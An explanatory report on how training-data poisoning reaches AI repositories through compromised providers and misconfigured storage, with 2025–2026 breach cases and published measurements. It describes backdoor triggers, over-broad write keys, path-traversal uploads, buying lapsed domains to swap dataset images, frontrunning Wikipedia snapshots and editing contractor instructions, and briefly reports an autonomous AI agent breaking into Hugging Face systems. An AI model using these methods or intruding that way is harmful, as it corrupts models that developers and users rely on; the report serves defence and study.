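# How compromised data providers and misconfigured entry points let malicious samples into AI training repositories

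## How training data reaches a central repository and who can write to it

A large AI model acquires its abilities from training data: text, images, code and records of human judgement that a training program uses to adjust the model's internal numbers. No developer writes all of this material itself. Anthropic used more than ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text for Claude Opus 5, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Its sources included public collections such as Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), licensed and private datasets from third parties, its own web crawler, conversations that users had agreed to share, the output of other models, and physical texts. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic also named data-labelling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

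A data provider is any outside party that supplies, labels, hosts or holds training data. The developer collects data from providers into a central repository, a shared store that its training runs draw from. An entry point is any interface, storage location or credential that lets someone write data into the pipeline feeding this repository. An outsider who takes over a provider, or finds an entry point that allows unauthorized writes, can place malicious samples in the repository without breaking into the developer's core systems.

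NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. These poisoned samples are meant to change how the resulting model behaves. Some attackers only want the model to perform worse, while others want a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a paper on AI agents, gives an example of a sample that pairs a trigger with an action that sends private data to an outsider. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker must first place the trigger in the training data and later present it to the finished model. In between, the model can behave normally, so ordinary performance tests may miss the backdoor.

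Poisoned samples may not look wrong either. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only a sample's label from "clean-label" attacks, which alter the input but keep its correct label. Most backdoor attacks change both the input and the label, or use samples made from scratch.

### One example on its way to a training run

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a provider to produce examples that will train its model to write better database scripts. A contractor opens the provider's work tool, reads a request for a script that backs up a database every night, and types an ideal answer. In a poisoned version of this example, the request also contains an odd phrase, and the script in the answer sends a copy of the database to a stranger's server.

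At this point the contractor, the reviewers, the project's administrators and anyone who controls the tool's software can write. People do most of the checking. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes an annotation schema, which sets out the permitted labels, the instructions and a policy for settling disagreements. A reviewer who compares the answer with those instructions is looking for poor work, which is common. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) notes that wrong labels survive careful manual labelling even in simple image tasks. A reviewer who catches the bad script may therefore take it for a mistake.

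The finished example then goes to the developer's storage, often a bucket (a named container for files in a cloud service such as Amazon's S3). The provider may send a file, or the work tool may write to the bucket directly. *Set up Amazon S3 cloud storage*, a manual page for the labelling tool Label Studio, describes the direct method. An administrator enters an access key in the tool's settings, and the tool exports annotations to the bucket automatically. Anyone who holds that key, or controls the server that holds it, can write to the bucket. The storage service checks the key and its permissions, but not whether the database script is malicious.

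A careful developer receives the file in a staging area, which is separate storage for data that has not yet passed inspection. The provider's account and the developer's import program can both write there. If there is no staging area, the provider's key gives write access to the central repository itself. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, advises checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before import, refusing to store anything suspicious, and digitally signing the data when it comes in. The signature lets the developer detect later tampering, but it does not help with a sample that was already bad when the developer signed it.

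Programs then clean the data by discarding files that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and sometimes score what remains for quality. The accounts that run these programs have write access, and the engineers who configure them have a less visible form of it. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a change to a routing rule can alter the make-up of a dataset while the sources and the training code stay the same. Hu and colleagues consider the usual cleaning rules simple enough for an attacker to evade. They also describe how some selection methods favour samples about which existing models are uncertain, so an attacker can craft poisoned samples that score high on uncertainty so that the developer's program selects them.

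Removing duplicates offers little protection against a sample that appears only once. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran simulated malicious web comments through a standard set of filters in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, and the deduplication step did not change how many survived. Deduplication is still among the methods that developers name in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions "deduplication and classification", and the company uses the same words for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

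The example now enters the central repository. In a strict design, only the import program can add to it, but in looser ones researchers, administrators and automated jobs may also have write permission. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed database where feasible, with each revision stored as a new entry signed by the person who made it. An engineer then takes a snapshot of the repository, which is a fixed, versioned copy of the dataset at one moment. Cesarano and Monperrus name DVC and lakeFS as tools for this. Snapshots should be read-only, but someone still chooses which one a training run will use.

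Finally, the training program reads the snapshot. The NSA wants the developer to verify the database's certificate at this point, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails. The contractor's bad script would pass because nobody has changed it since it arrived, and integrity checks detect only changes. Along the whole path, only the provider's review, the inspection in staging and the cleaning filters check what the script does.

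### Two routes in

The first route is through the data provider. A dishonest worker needs no technical skill, because the account is genuine and the samples arrive through the proper channel. Anthropic's system card says that workers from data work platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In preference selection, the worker picks the better of two answers, so a worker can poison the data with a dishonest choice that leaves no suspicious text to find. In adversarial testing, the developer pays workers to write odd and hostile text, so suspicious text is not by itself a sign of poisoning.

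An attacker with a stolen credential can do more than a worker can, particularly if the credential belongs to an administrator or gives access to the storage bucket. Writing directly to the bucket bypasses the provider's reviewers. Compromised software gives an attacker similar access, and there are many packages to target. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects typical of an AI system pull in 11,508 other packages. Attackers can also use compromised software to steal credentials. In early 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to AI models, and used it to collect cloud credentials.

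A provider can also be sold. The new owner inherits the contracts, the worker accounts and any keys that still work, and the developer's pipeline may not detect the sale. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a milder case of undetected change, in which a vendor alters its cleaning procedures and the effects reach the customer's dataset unnoticed unless the customer recorded the state of the source at the time.

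The second route is a badly configured entry point, which can let in malicious samples even if no provider is hostile. In the simplest case, the owner of a storage bucket has given the public write permission, so anyone who learns the bucket's name can upload files.

An over-broad key is harder to spot. It breaks the rule of least privilege, under which each person, program or key gets only the permissions its task needs. Appen, a data provider, publishes two sample policies for customers who connect an S3 bucket. The first permits reading and listing. The second, for customers who also want to write to the bucket, adds uploading and deletion but has the same label, "AllowReadOnlyOperations". Amazon enforces the listed permissions and ignores the label, so an administrator who audits policies by their labels would miss the extra permissions. Both policies also cover every file in the bucket.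 If a customer stores several providers' deliveries in one bucket and copies the second policy unchanged, each provider with that access can overwrite the others' work. Appen also offers a separate switch, "Allow writes to this provider", and lets customers read from one location and write to another, which is safer.

Other providers' instructions leave a similar choice to the customer. The steps in Sama's *Choosing an asset sourcing and hosting option* assign a role that can write to Microsoft's cloud storage, with a read-only role as the alternative. Label Studio's sample policy also includes permissions to upload and delete, followed by a note on when each is necessary. A customer who copies the example can therefore grant more access than the job requires, although none of this is evidence of a breach.

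An interface without authentication lets anyone who finds its address upload files without a key. This can happen when a developer builds an upload service for internal use and somebody later connects it to the internet. Another fault occurs when the program that receives the file doesn't check the file path. Suppose it saves each upload under a name that the sender chooses. Because "../" commonly means "go up one folder", a name that begins with it can place the file outside the staging area in a neighbouring folder, perhaps one whose contents the cleaning programs treat as already checked.

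The last failure on this route, the expired address, can occur when a dataset consists of links. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, distinguish the aggregator, who compiles the list, from the hosts, who store the content, and the creators, who made it. If a host lets a web domain lapse, a stranger can register it and become a creator, supplying content to anyone who later downloads the dataset. Social media accounts can lapse in the same way. The aggregator can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Downloaders can then discard any file that no longer matches its hash.

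The two routes bypass different checks. A hostile provider has valid credentials, so access control alone will not stop it, while a stranger who uploads through an open entry point bypasses the provider's reviewers. Some cases fit neither route neatly. Developers accept user feedback on purpose, and Hu and colleagues count it as a possible source of harmful samples. *Malice in Agentland* considers developers who train agents on recordings of other agents at work. An attacker who controls part of the recorded agent's environment can shape the recording without accessing the pipeline.

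### Reading, adding, altering, deleting

Many reports of exposed training data concern only read access. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, for example, describes a provider's spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. The public could read the spreadsheet but may not have been able to edit it, because cloud services grant the two permissions separately. A provider often needs only read access. Scale AI's *AWS S3* page explains how the company takes on a role in the customer's cloud account to fetch material for its workers, and read access is enough for that task.

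Read access alone has some value to a poisoner. NIST notes that knowledge of the training data can be crucial to stronger attacks even when the attacker cannot modify the data. Someone who has seen a provider's instructions and accepted answers knows what a reviewer expects. If the exposed files include a working key, the attacker can use it to gain write access.

Write access can allow someone to add new samples or alter existing ones. An added sample leaves the others intact, and an investigator can look for it among recent arrivals. An altered sample is harder to detect because the file keeps its name, its location and perhaps its record of approval. In S3, permission to upload usually allows both, because uploading a file under an existing name replaces the old one, so a key intended only for adding samples can also alter them. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional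 writes* explains that an upload request can include a condition that makes it fail if a file with that name already exists, and that the bucket's owner can enforce this condition for everyone.

Deleting data requires a separate permission. NIST's definition of poisoning covers inserting and modifying data but not deleting it, though deletion can also change a model. If an attacker removes examples of an assistant declining dangerous requests, the next model has fewer of them to learn from.

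### Why a central repository multiplies the damage

A poisoned file in one project's folder threatens only that project until the developer accepts it into the central repository, where it can reach every model whose training run draws on that part of the store. Deleting the file from the repository later doesn't change earlier snapshots that contain it or the models trained on them. The damage can also spread without the file. The NSA guidance warns that bad data can compromise further models built on a compromised one, and NIST notes that a small number of general-purpose models now support a wide range of applications.

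Undoing contamination depends on provenance, the record of where a sample came from, who handled it and how it was changed. Sheh and Geappen compare it to batch numbers on processed food, which let a manufacturer recall only the contaminated batch. AI developers cannot always do the equivalent. Cesarano and Monperrus report that after researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public image dataset, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it. That case involved no known poisoner, but deliberate poisoning would create the same tracing problem. Centralisation does help the defender in one way, because a single store is easier to guard and audit than dozens of scattered folders.

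### Could it be read, could it be written, did it reach a model?

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns whether outsiders can read the stored data, whether they can write to it, or whether their changes reach training. Evidence for one does not establish the next. A public folder shows that outsiders can read the data. Showing that they can write to it requires proof of write permission, such as a harmless test upload that the owner has authorised. Showing that their changes reach training requires evidence that a changed sample survived cleaning, entered a snapshot and went into a training run.

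The gap between the second and third questions can be wide. Graf and colleagues measured it for comments on public web pages, using simulated comments so as not to harm real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

where each of the later terms assumes success at the stage before. They detected comment systems on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters, which gives about 0.13% overall. Advertisements failed at the second term, because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. A file from a paid provider would face much better odds, since the developer has asked for it and intends to use it.

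Poisoned data that reaches a model does not necessarily change it. Graf and colleagues tested the effect separately by training small models on data with known amounts of poison. The models came to favour the attacker's preferred company over its rival, but later training on clean instructions removed much of this effect. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Outside the laboratory, the third question, whether the poison changed the model, is the hardest to answer because the evidence is in the developer's snapshots and training logs, which outsiders rarely see.

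## Case reports of breaches and lapses at data providers

The public learns about compromised providers mainly from company notices and news reports. Three cases are documented well enough to follow by date. Intruders got into Mercor and Fireworks AI in 2026, and Scale AI left working documents open to the public in 2025. In each case, fairly good evidence shows that outsiders could read material connected with AI development. The evidence that they could add to or change it is weaker, and no account of these cases shows a poisoned sample reaching a model.

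### Mercor, March and April 2026

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was valued at $10 billion and that its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An intruder at Mercor may therefore be close to accessing the training data of three competing developers.

The trouble began in March 2026 with the attack on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to AI models. According to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, the malicious code came in through a compromised dependency, another package that LiteLLM relies on. Organisations that installed a bad release ran the attackers' code on their own machines, where it could collect passwords and keys. Benzinga named a criminal group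 called TeamPCP as the suspected attacker. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* described a wider TeamPCP campaign to plant credential-stealing code in popular developer tools. The campaign does not seem to have singled out training data, and Mercor, which worked for AI developers, was one of many victims.

Mercor had confirmed the breach by April 2. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* cited a company statement that Mercor was one of thousands of affected firms, and Particle.news reported that the company had brought in outside forensic investigators. Fortune wrote that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data, and mentioned unconfirmed reports that intruders had obtained datasets used by some of Mercor's customers and information about those customers' secret projects.

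Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to be selling about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The claim remains unproven, and the group has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Even if accurate, the figure would be little help in judging what was taken, because 4 terabytes could be a modest collection of video or an enormous amount of text.

By April 4 Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Particle.news reported that some contractors on Meta projects could no longer log hours. OpenAI kept its Mercor projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, and a spokesperson said the incident did not affect OpenAI's user data. The Next Web also reported an investigation at Anthropic, which did not immediately reply to Benzinga's request for comment.

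Meta's pause made sense as protection against poisoning as well as theft, since it stopped new deliveries from a provider that an intruder might still have had access to. It could not remove samples Meta had accepted between the LiteLLM compromise and the pause. Those samples may already have been in Meta's repository, and Meta would have to trace and recall them.

OpenAI's public statements concern whether outsiders had seen its data. A developer worried about poisoning would also need to know whether the samples Mercor delivered after the compromise matched what its experts had written. To check this, Mercor would need copies from before the compromise or records that the intruders could not change. OpenAI may well have checked this privately.

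The consequences continued after the first week. The Next Web reported a class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people. By August, the OECD entry said the LiteLLM attack had reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Those figures show how widely the malicious package spread, but not how many of the organisations held training data or whether anyone altered it.

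The intruders probably read some of Mercor's data, though no one has publicly confirmed which customers' datasets they reached. Whether they could also write to those datasets depends on which keys Mercor held. A provider that uploads data directly to a customer's storage bucket needs a key with write permission, and credential-stealing code could have collected such a key. The reporting does not show that Mercor had such keys or that the attackers used one.

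### Fireworks AI, October and November 2026

Fireworks AI runs openly available models for other companies and also trains models on customers' data. It has more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor and the productivity software maker Notion, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks counts as a data provider here because it held customers' datasets and keys to data that customers stored elsewhere, although, unlike Mercor, it does not employ experts to write samples.

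On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) uses the companies' own notices to trace what followed. The intruder had reached the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs) of some customers' evaluation jobs. Customers had stored API keys and access tokens in these variables. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (requests to running models and the responses).

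A separate intrusion at Fireworks followed on October 24, a day after a security incident at a cloud company that hosted its research machines. Fireworks said the intruder used this company to reach Fireworks' development machines and "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact" (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data (Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal).

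On November 9 Fireworks published a longer account, which said that the intrusion it had found on October 6 had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. "Affected" could mean that the intruder read these files, copied them or changed them. The difference matters much more for a dataset or a half-trained model than for an invoice. Someone who could overwrite a half-trained model could corrupt it without poisoning any data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarised the update as describing unauthorised access and leakage, which suggests that the intruder read the files rather than changed them.

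杨 reported that Fireworks temporarily closed self-service dataset uploads and downloads for some services, including dataset-based training, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. The upload and download restrictions would help against both tampering and theft, but they are not evidence that anyone had uploaded bad data. Fireworks also said it had found no impact on its Training SDK, a toolkit for training models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

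The attackers' apparent motive also makes poisoning seem less likely. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Greig quoted Google researchers who had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in other LLMjacking cases. A thief reselling computing time gains little from altering a customer's dataset, though the same access could be useful to an attacker with a different aim.

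#### The key that Cursor had issued

The fullest public account of how the breach at Fireworks spread is *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13 by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket through which the two companies shared data. An attacker obtained the key, which Cursor said Fireworks had exposed, and copied data from the bucket.

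The bucket held traces, which are step-by-step records of coding agents at work. Most dated from 2025, and all came from sessions in which the user had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train models on them. This makes the breach one of the clearer public cases of an outsider reaching material meant for possible training use, although Cursor did not say whether any model had learned from these traces. Cursor said the breach exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode.

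Cursor allowed only read access to the bucket, which limited the damage. The attacker could not use the key to add, replace or delete traces. If the key had also permitted uploading, as Appen's second sample policy does, the attacker could have rewritten the traces under their original names, and anyone who later trained on the bucket would have received the attacker's versions.

A coding agent's trace can include whatever the agent saw while it worked, which sometimes includes a password or a key. Cursor had failed to redact a small number of these. Fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials in the exposed traces, but the attacker used a few working ones to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails, and further credentials that users had sent to the support team.

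One of the stolen credentials gave the attacker write access to a different system, the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. On October 29 the attacker used it to add modified copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Users who requested certain versions of the extension could receive the attacker's copy. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, a malicious version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious extension tried to set up a lasting remote login on each machine. On most computers the login would have failed because the extension lacked administrator rights, but it still added the attacker's key and sent details of the machine to the attacker's server.

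The attacker therefore went from being able to read one bucket to being able to replace software in another system. So a developer that shares training data with a provider has to consider what the files contain as well as what the provider's key permits. Cursor has since expanded its scanning for secrets and, where possible, restricted the network locations from which its service providers' credentials work.

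The cache tampering also shows that an attacker can change the copy people download without touching the original. Open VSX, the public source where Cursor's marketplace got the extension, never contained the malware. A dataset can be compromised in the same way if a training program reads from a mirror or a cached copy. Checking the copy against a hash from the original source would expose the change, unless the attacker could also replace the hash.

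The read-only setting covered Cursor's bucket, but would not have protected any copy of the data on Fireworks' development machines, where an intruder had run a program. Companies that train models for others often have to load customers' data onto their own machines first. Cursor reported no changes to such a copy, and the coverage of Fireworks' updates mentions none.

A compromised extension could in principle also be used to poison training data, through the kind of attack on an agent's environment that *Malice in Agentland* considered. Someone with remote access to a developer's computer could alter the files that a coding agent reads there, and the resulting trace might later enter a training set. This would be a slow and uncertain way to poison a model. Cursor said it had worked with the hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, and did not indicate that anyone had tried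 to poison training data this way.

Cursor's account makes clear that the attacker could read data. It also indicates that the attacker could write to the marketplace cache but could not use the stolen key to write to the shared bucket. Cursor said the incident did not affect its production systems, official updates or customers' code repositories, among other things. It did not report comparing its training traces with earlier copies, so the main evidence that they were not altered is that the key lacked write permission.

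#### Why Uber's alarms stayed silent

An intruder used a provider's stolen credentials to read images of driver's licences in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for the provider to work in. TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks, according to Bot Mutiny. Uber later put the number of people affected at 149,346. Its public account does not describe the images as training data, but the case is relevant here because it shows a gap in Uber's monitoring.

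In David's timeline, Uber learned of the problem three days after Fireworks did. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6 and began containing it. An intruder accessed Uber's data on October 7, which suggests that at least one stolen credential still worked a day later. The provider told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its data connections. The investigation did not determine until October 13 that the intruder had used the credentials on Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

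Uber's systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Neglect does not seem to be the reason, since Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage and followed the company's usual processes, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*. Many alerts respond to a failed login, an unknown account or an attempt to do something forbidden. An intruder who logs in as the provider and opens files the provider is supposed to open triggers none of these.

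Write access could be even harder to monitor this way. If a provider delivers new samples every day, the developer expects to see new files from its account. An alert based on an unusual location or an unusually large transfer might still catch an intruder who copies a whole bucket, but it would be much less likely to catch one who adds a few hundred text files to a normal delivery.

One of Uber's protections did work. The stolen credentials gave no access to other Uber systems, so the intruder, unlike Cursor's attacker, could not move from the provider's storage into the rest of the company.

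### Scale AI, June 2025

Scale AI pays large numbers of contractors to write, label and rate training data for other companies. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that it was able to open 85 Google Docs connected with Scale's work for customers. The documents were public, and anyone with the link could edit some of them. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing.

Edit access to these documents is more serious than read access because contractors follow the instructions in them to produce training samples. Someone who changes the instructions can change the samples without logging in to the work tool or the developer's storage.

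The provider of database scripts in the earlier example might instruct contractors to store backups on the customer's own server. An outsider could open the instructions through a public link and change one line so that the preferred answer sends every backup to a particular outside service. Contractors who trust the document would then write scripts that do this. Reviewers would approve the scripts because they check them against the same document, and they might reject work from a contractor who remembers the old rule.

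Every later check would then work as designed and still miss the problem, because the samples' provenance would correctly list the people who wrote and reviewed them, and their hashes would match. If the outsider restored the original line a week later, the instructions would also look right to anyone who read only the current version. The provider could still find the change in the Google Docs edit history, but only if someone thought to look there.

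This method is limited because many people read a project's instructions, and a strange new rule is likely to prompt questions. An instruction to put the same odd phrase in every tenth request, which a backdoor might need, would probably stand out. A small change in preference, such as favouring one company's product, would be easier to pass off as a customer's decision. Editing instructions therefore seems better suited to giving a model a general bias than to planting a hidden trigger. Business Insider showed that outsiders could have edited some documents, but not that any did so or that an edit changed a sample.

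Weak screening of workers can also let in bad data without an intrusion. Also in June 2025, *Inc.* reported that Scale had struggled with spam from contractors on work for Google, meaning submissions from people who want to be paid without doing the task properly. Scale disputed the article and said it removed spam before sending data to customers.

Spammers differ from poisoners in that they want money for little effort, and their bad answers do not necessarily push a model in any one direction. But both test how well a provider decides whom to admit to a project and which submissions to accept. A large amount of spam suggests that admission is not working well, so the review of submissions has to catch everything. Spam is often fairly easy to catch because it is careless or repetitive, whereas a patient attacker could do honest work for weeks and insert a bad sample only occasionally.

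Contractors on the Google project could write to the data because the project paid them to do so. *Inc.* and Scale disagree about how well Scale dealt with the bad submissions, and the evidence does not show how many, if any, ended up in a Google model. Even a confirmed case would show only that poor-quality data had reached a model. To call it poisoning, an investigator would also need evidence that someone had meant to change the model's behaviour.

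### No confirmed injection in these cases

The notices and news reports on Mercor, Fireworks and its customers, and Scale AI contain no confirmed case of a poisoned sample passing through the provider into a developer's model. There may still be a confirmed case at another company, or an unreported one at these.

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for much of the AI field, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

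That is useful to know because many developers download from Hugging Face, and an altered public dataset could spread widely. But it doesn't prove that nothing changed. Hugging Face published its statement within days of detecting the intrusion, while it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. The statement about tampering covered public, user-facing datasets, but the confirmed access was to internal ones.

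The closest confirmed cases involve software rather than datasets. Attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, and another attacker put a malicious extension where Cursor users would download it. Both gained write access to a trusted source and used it to send harmful material to the source's users. Attackers can therefore already tamper with a supply chain, so a lack of that skill is not what stops them from poisoning a dataset in the same way.

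The criminals in these cases may have had better uses for their access than poisoning training data. Malicious software can begin sending back credentials within minutes, and stolen credentials are easy to sell. A poisoned sample has no effect until a developer trains on it, and the attacker then has to find a way to profit from the change. This could take months, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. A criminal looking for quick money would normally choose theft. A government or competitor that wanted to influence a particular model might be more patient, so we can infer little about how such an attacker would behave from these cases.

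### Why case reports undercount alteration

Thefts tend to be discovered because thieves try to profit from them. Lapsus$ advertised the data it claimed to have taken from Mercor. LLMjackers run up large bills that somebody eventually notices. Uber's stolen records contained personal details, and the company sent notices to state attorneys general. An attacker who alters a training sample has no reason to advertise it, because the attack depends on nobody noticing. The change may also cause no unusual bill and need not expose anyone's personal details.

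Poisoned training data also gives investigators less to search for than malware does. After the attack on its marketplace, Cursor could publish the address of the attacker's server, the hashes of the malicious files and the label on the attacker's login key, "svc-telemetry". Users could check their machines for that label with a short command. A poisoned sample may consist of ordinary sentences or working code, so investigators may have no string to search for until someone knows what the attacker wanted the model to learn.

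First accounts of a breach are often incomplete even when investigators are looking for ordinary theft. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to datasets, then confirmed that the intrusion had affected some of them. On October 29, Cursor named one malicious version of the extension, 2.1.313, and said there was no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later the company listed 2.1.312 as well. Both companies were honestly describing unfinished investigations, and it would have been a mistake to treat "no evidence" as a final answer.

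According to Notion's advisory, *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told Notion about the breach on November 2, nine days after the intrusion through the cloud company. Notion checked the affected dataset and found only synthetic test data. It disconnected from Fireworks on November 3 and deleted all its data there the next day. On November 6, Fireworks reported that the intruders might have reached customer data. The dataset Fireworks identified on November 8 included transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI.

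Deleting the data was a sensible way to prevent further theft, and Fireworks could still give Notion the affected dataset afterwards. If the concern had been that someone altered the data, investigators would also have wanted to compare the provider's copy with the original. A company that deletes such a copy before preserving it might not be able to find out what changed.

In both the Notion and Uber cases, the company learned of the problem from the provider. A developer in that position depends on the provider to detect the intrusion, work out whose data it affected and report it. Some providers will be worse at this than Fireworks, and a small one may keep no logs that would show an altered file. The developer might then never learn of an incident.

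Public reports can also make the problem look larger than it is. The breach at Fireworks produced notices and news stories about Fireworks, Cursor, Uber and Notion, which readers could mistake for four independent failures. But David points out that none of the public statements confirms a single intrusion behind the three customers' incidents, so treating them as one would also go beyond the evidence. Later accounts can also drop the uncertainty in earlier ones. Fortune wrote in early April that the Mercor breach "may have exposed" sensitive data, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) states as fact that it exposed customer data and AI training information.

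These errors do not cancel out, because duplicate reports and inflated claims mostly affect the count of thefts, which are already better documented than silent alteration. There are hardly any reports of silent alteration, and we would expect an absence of reports both if it never happened and if nobody detected it. Outsiders can learn more by testing how often storage, including storage that developers run, accepts writes from people who should not have access.

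## Measurements and authorised tests of exposed data stores

Since 2022, security researchers have checked whether data stores accept writes from outsiders by buying lapsed web domains, searching public code for working keys, and attacking the systems of clients who hired them to do so. Their findings are better evidence about write access than breach notices are, because a researcher can often see exactly what a link or key permits. They are weaker evidence about actual attacks, because a researcher who finds a writable store usually has no record of who accessed it earlier.

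### Datasets made of links

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten public image datasets that contain links instead of files. Most of them pair an image's web address with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. The compilers don't distribute the images themselves, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright, so anyone who wants the dataset runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever is there. The image may have changed since the compilers saw it. The paper uses the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this gap.

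The simplest way to change what an address returns is to buy its domain after the owner lets it lapse. The team looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired names were for sale, and calculated how much of each dataset a buyer could control by starting with the domains that offered the most images for the money. These are their results for six of the datasets:

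| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
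| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

The larger datasets contain hundreds of millions of images, so even these small shares amount to many images. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and the team estimated that controlling that many would cost $60.

Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, but a new dataset wasn't necessarily safe. The team checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of its images. Its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for the domains behind some of the earliest ones to expire.

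An attacker gains nothing from a domain if nobody still downloads the dataset. To measure this, the team bought six domains from each dataset, returned a "not found" error for every image, and logged requests for a year. About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from ordinary web crawlers. The team therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images the team controlled, including one from each of the six domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, this rule cut 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64. The team still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that it could have poisoned.

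This showed that outsiders could write to these datasets and that people were still collecting what they wrote. To test the effect on a model, the team altered a private copy of LAION-400M. A domain's buyer can change an image but not its caption, so the team looked for captions that already suited their purpose and replaced their images. With 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model misclassify a chosen picture, and more than 90% of the time in making an image-safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable.

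#### Had anyone done it already?

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. For CC-3M, they could compare against the original images. Only one domain met both criteria, and it belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. With a stricter comparison, they found two more domains, but both still had their original owners.

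They also found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M, but that search was weaker. They had only numerical summaries of the original images to compare against, and by that measure about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. These images were spread over 4.2 million domains, and the team inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes. A check of this size could easily have missed an attacker who had replaced a thousand images.

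### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Other datasets do contain files, which their compilers copy from a public site at set times. Wikipedia regularly publishes a complete copy of itself, and AI developers train on these copies. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next copy. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for making an edit just before the copying program reaches the page. The edit then stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site five minutes later.

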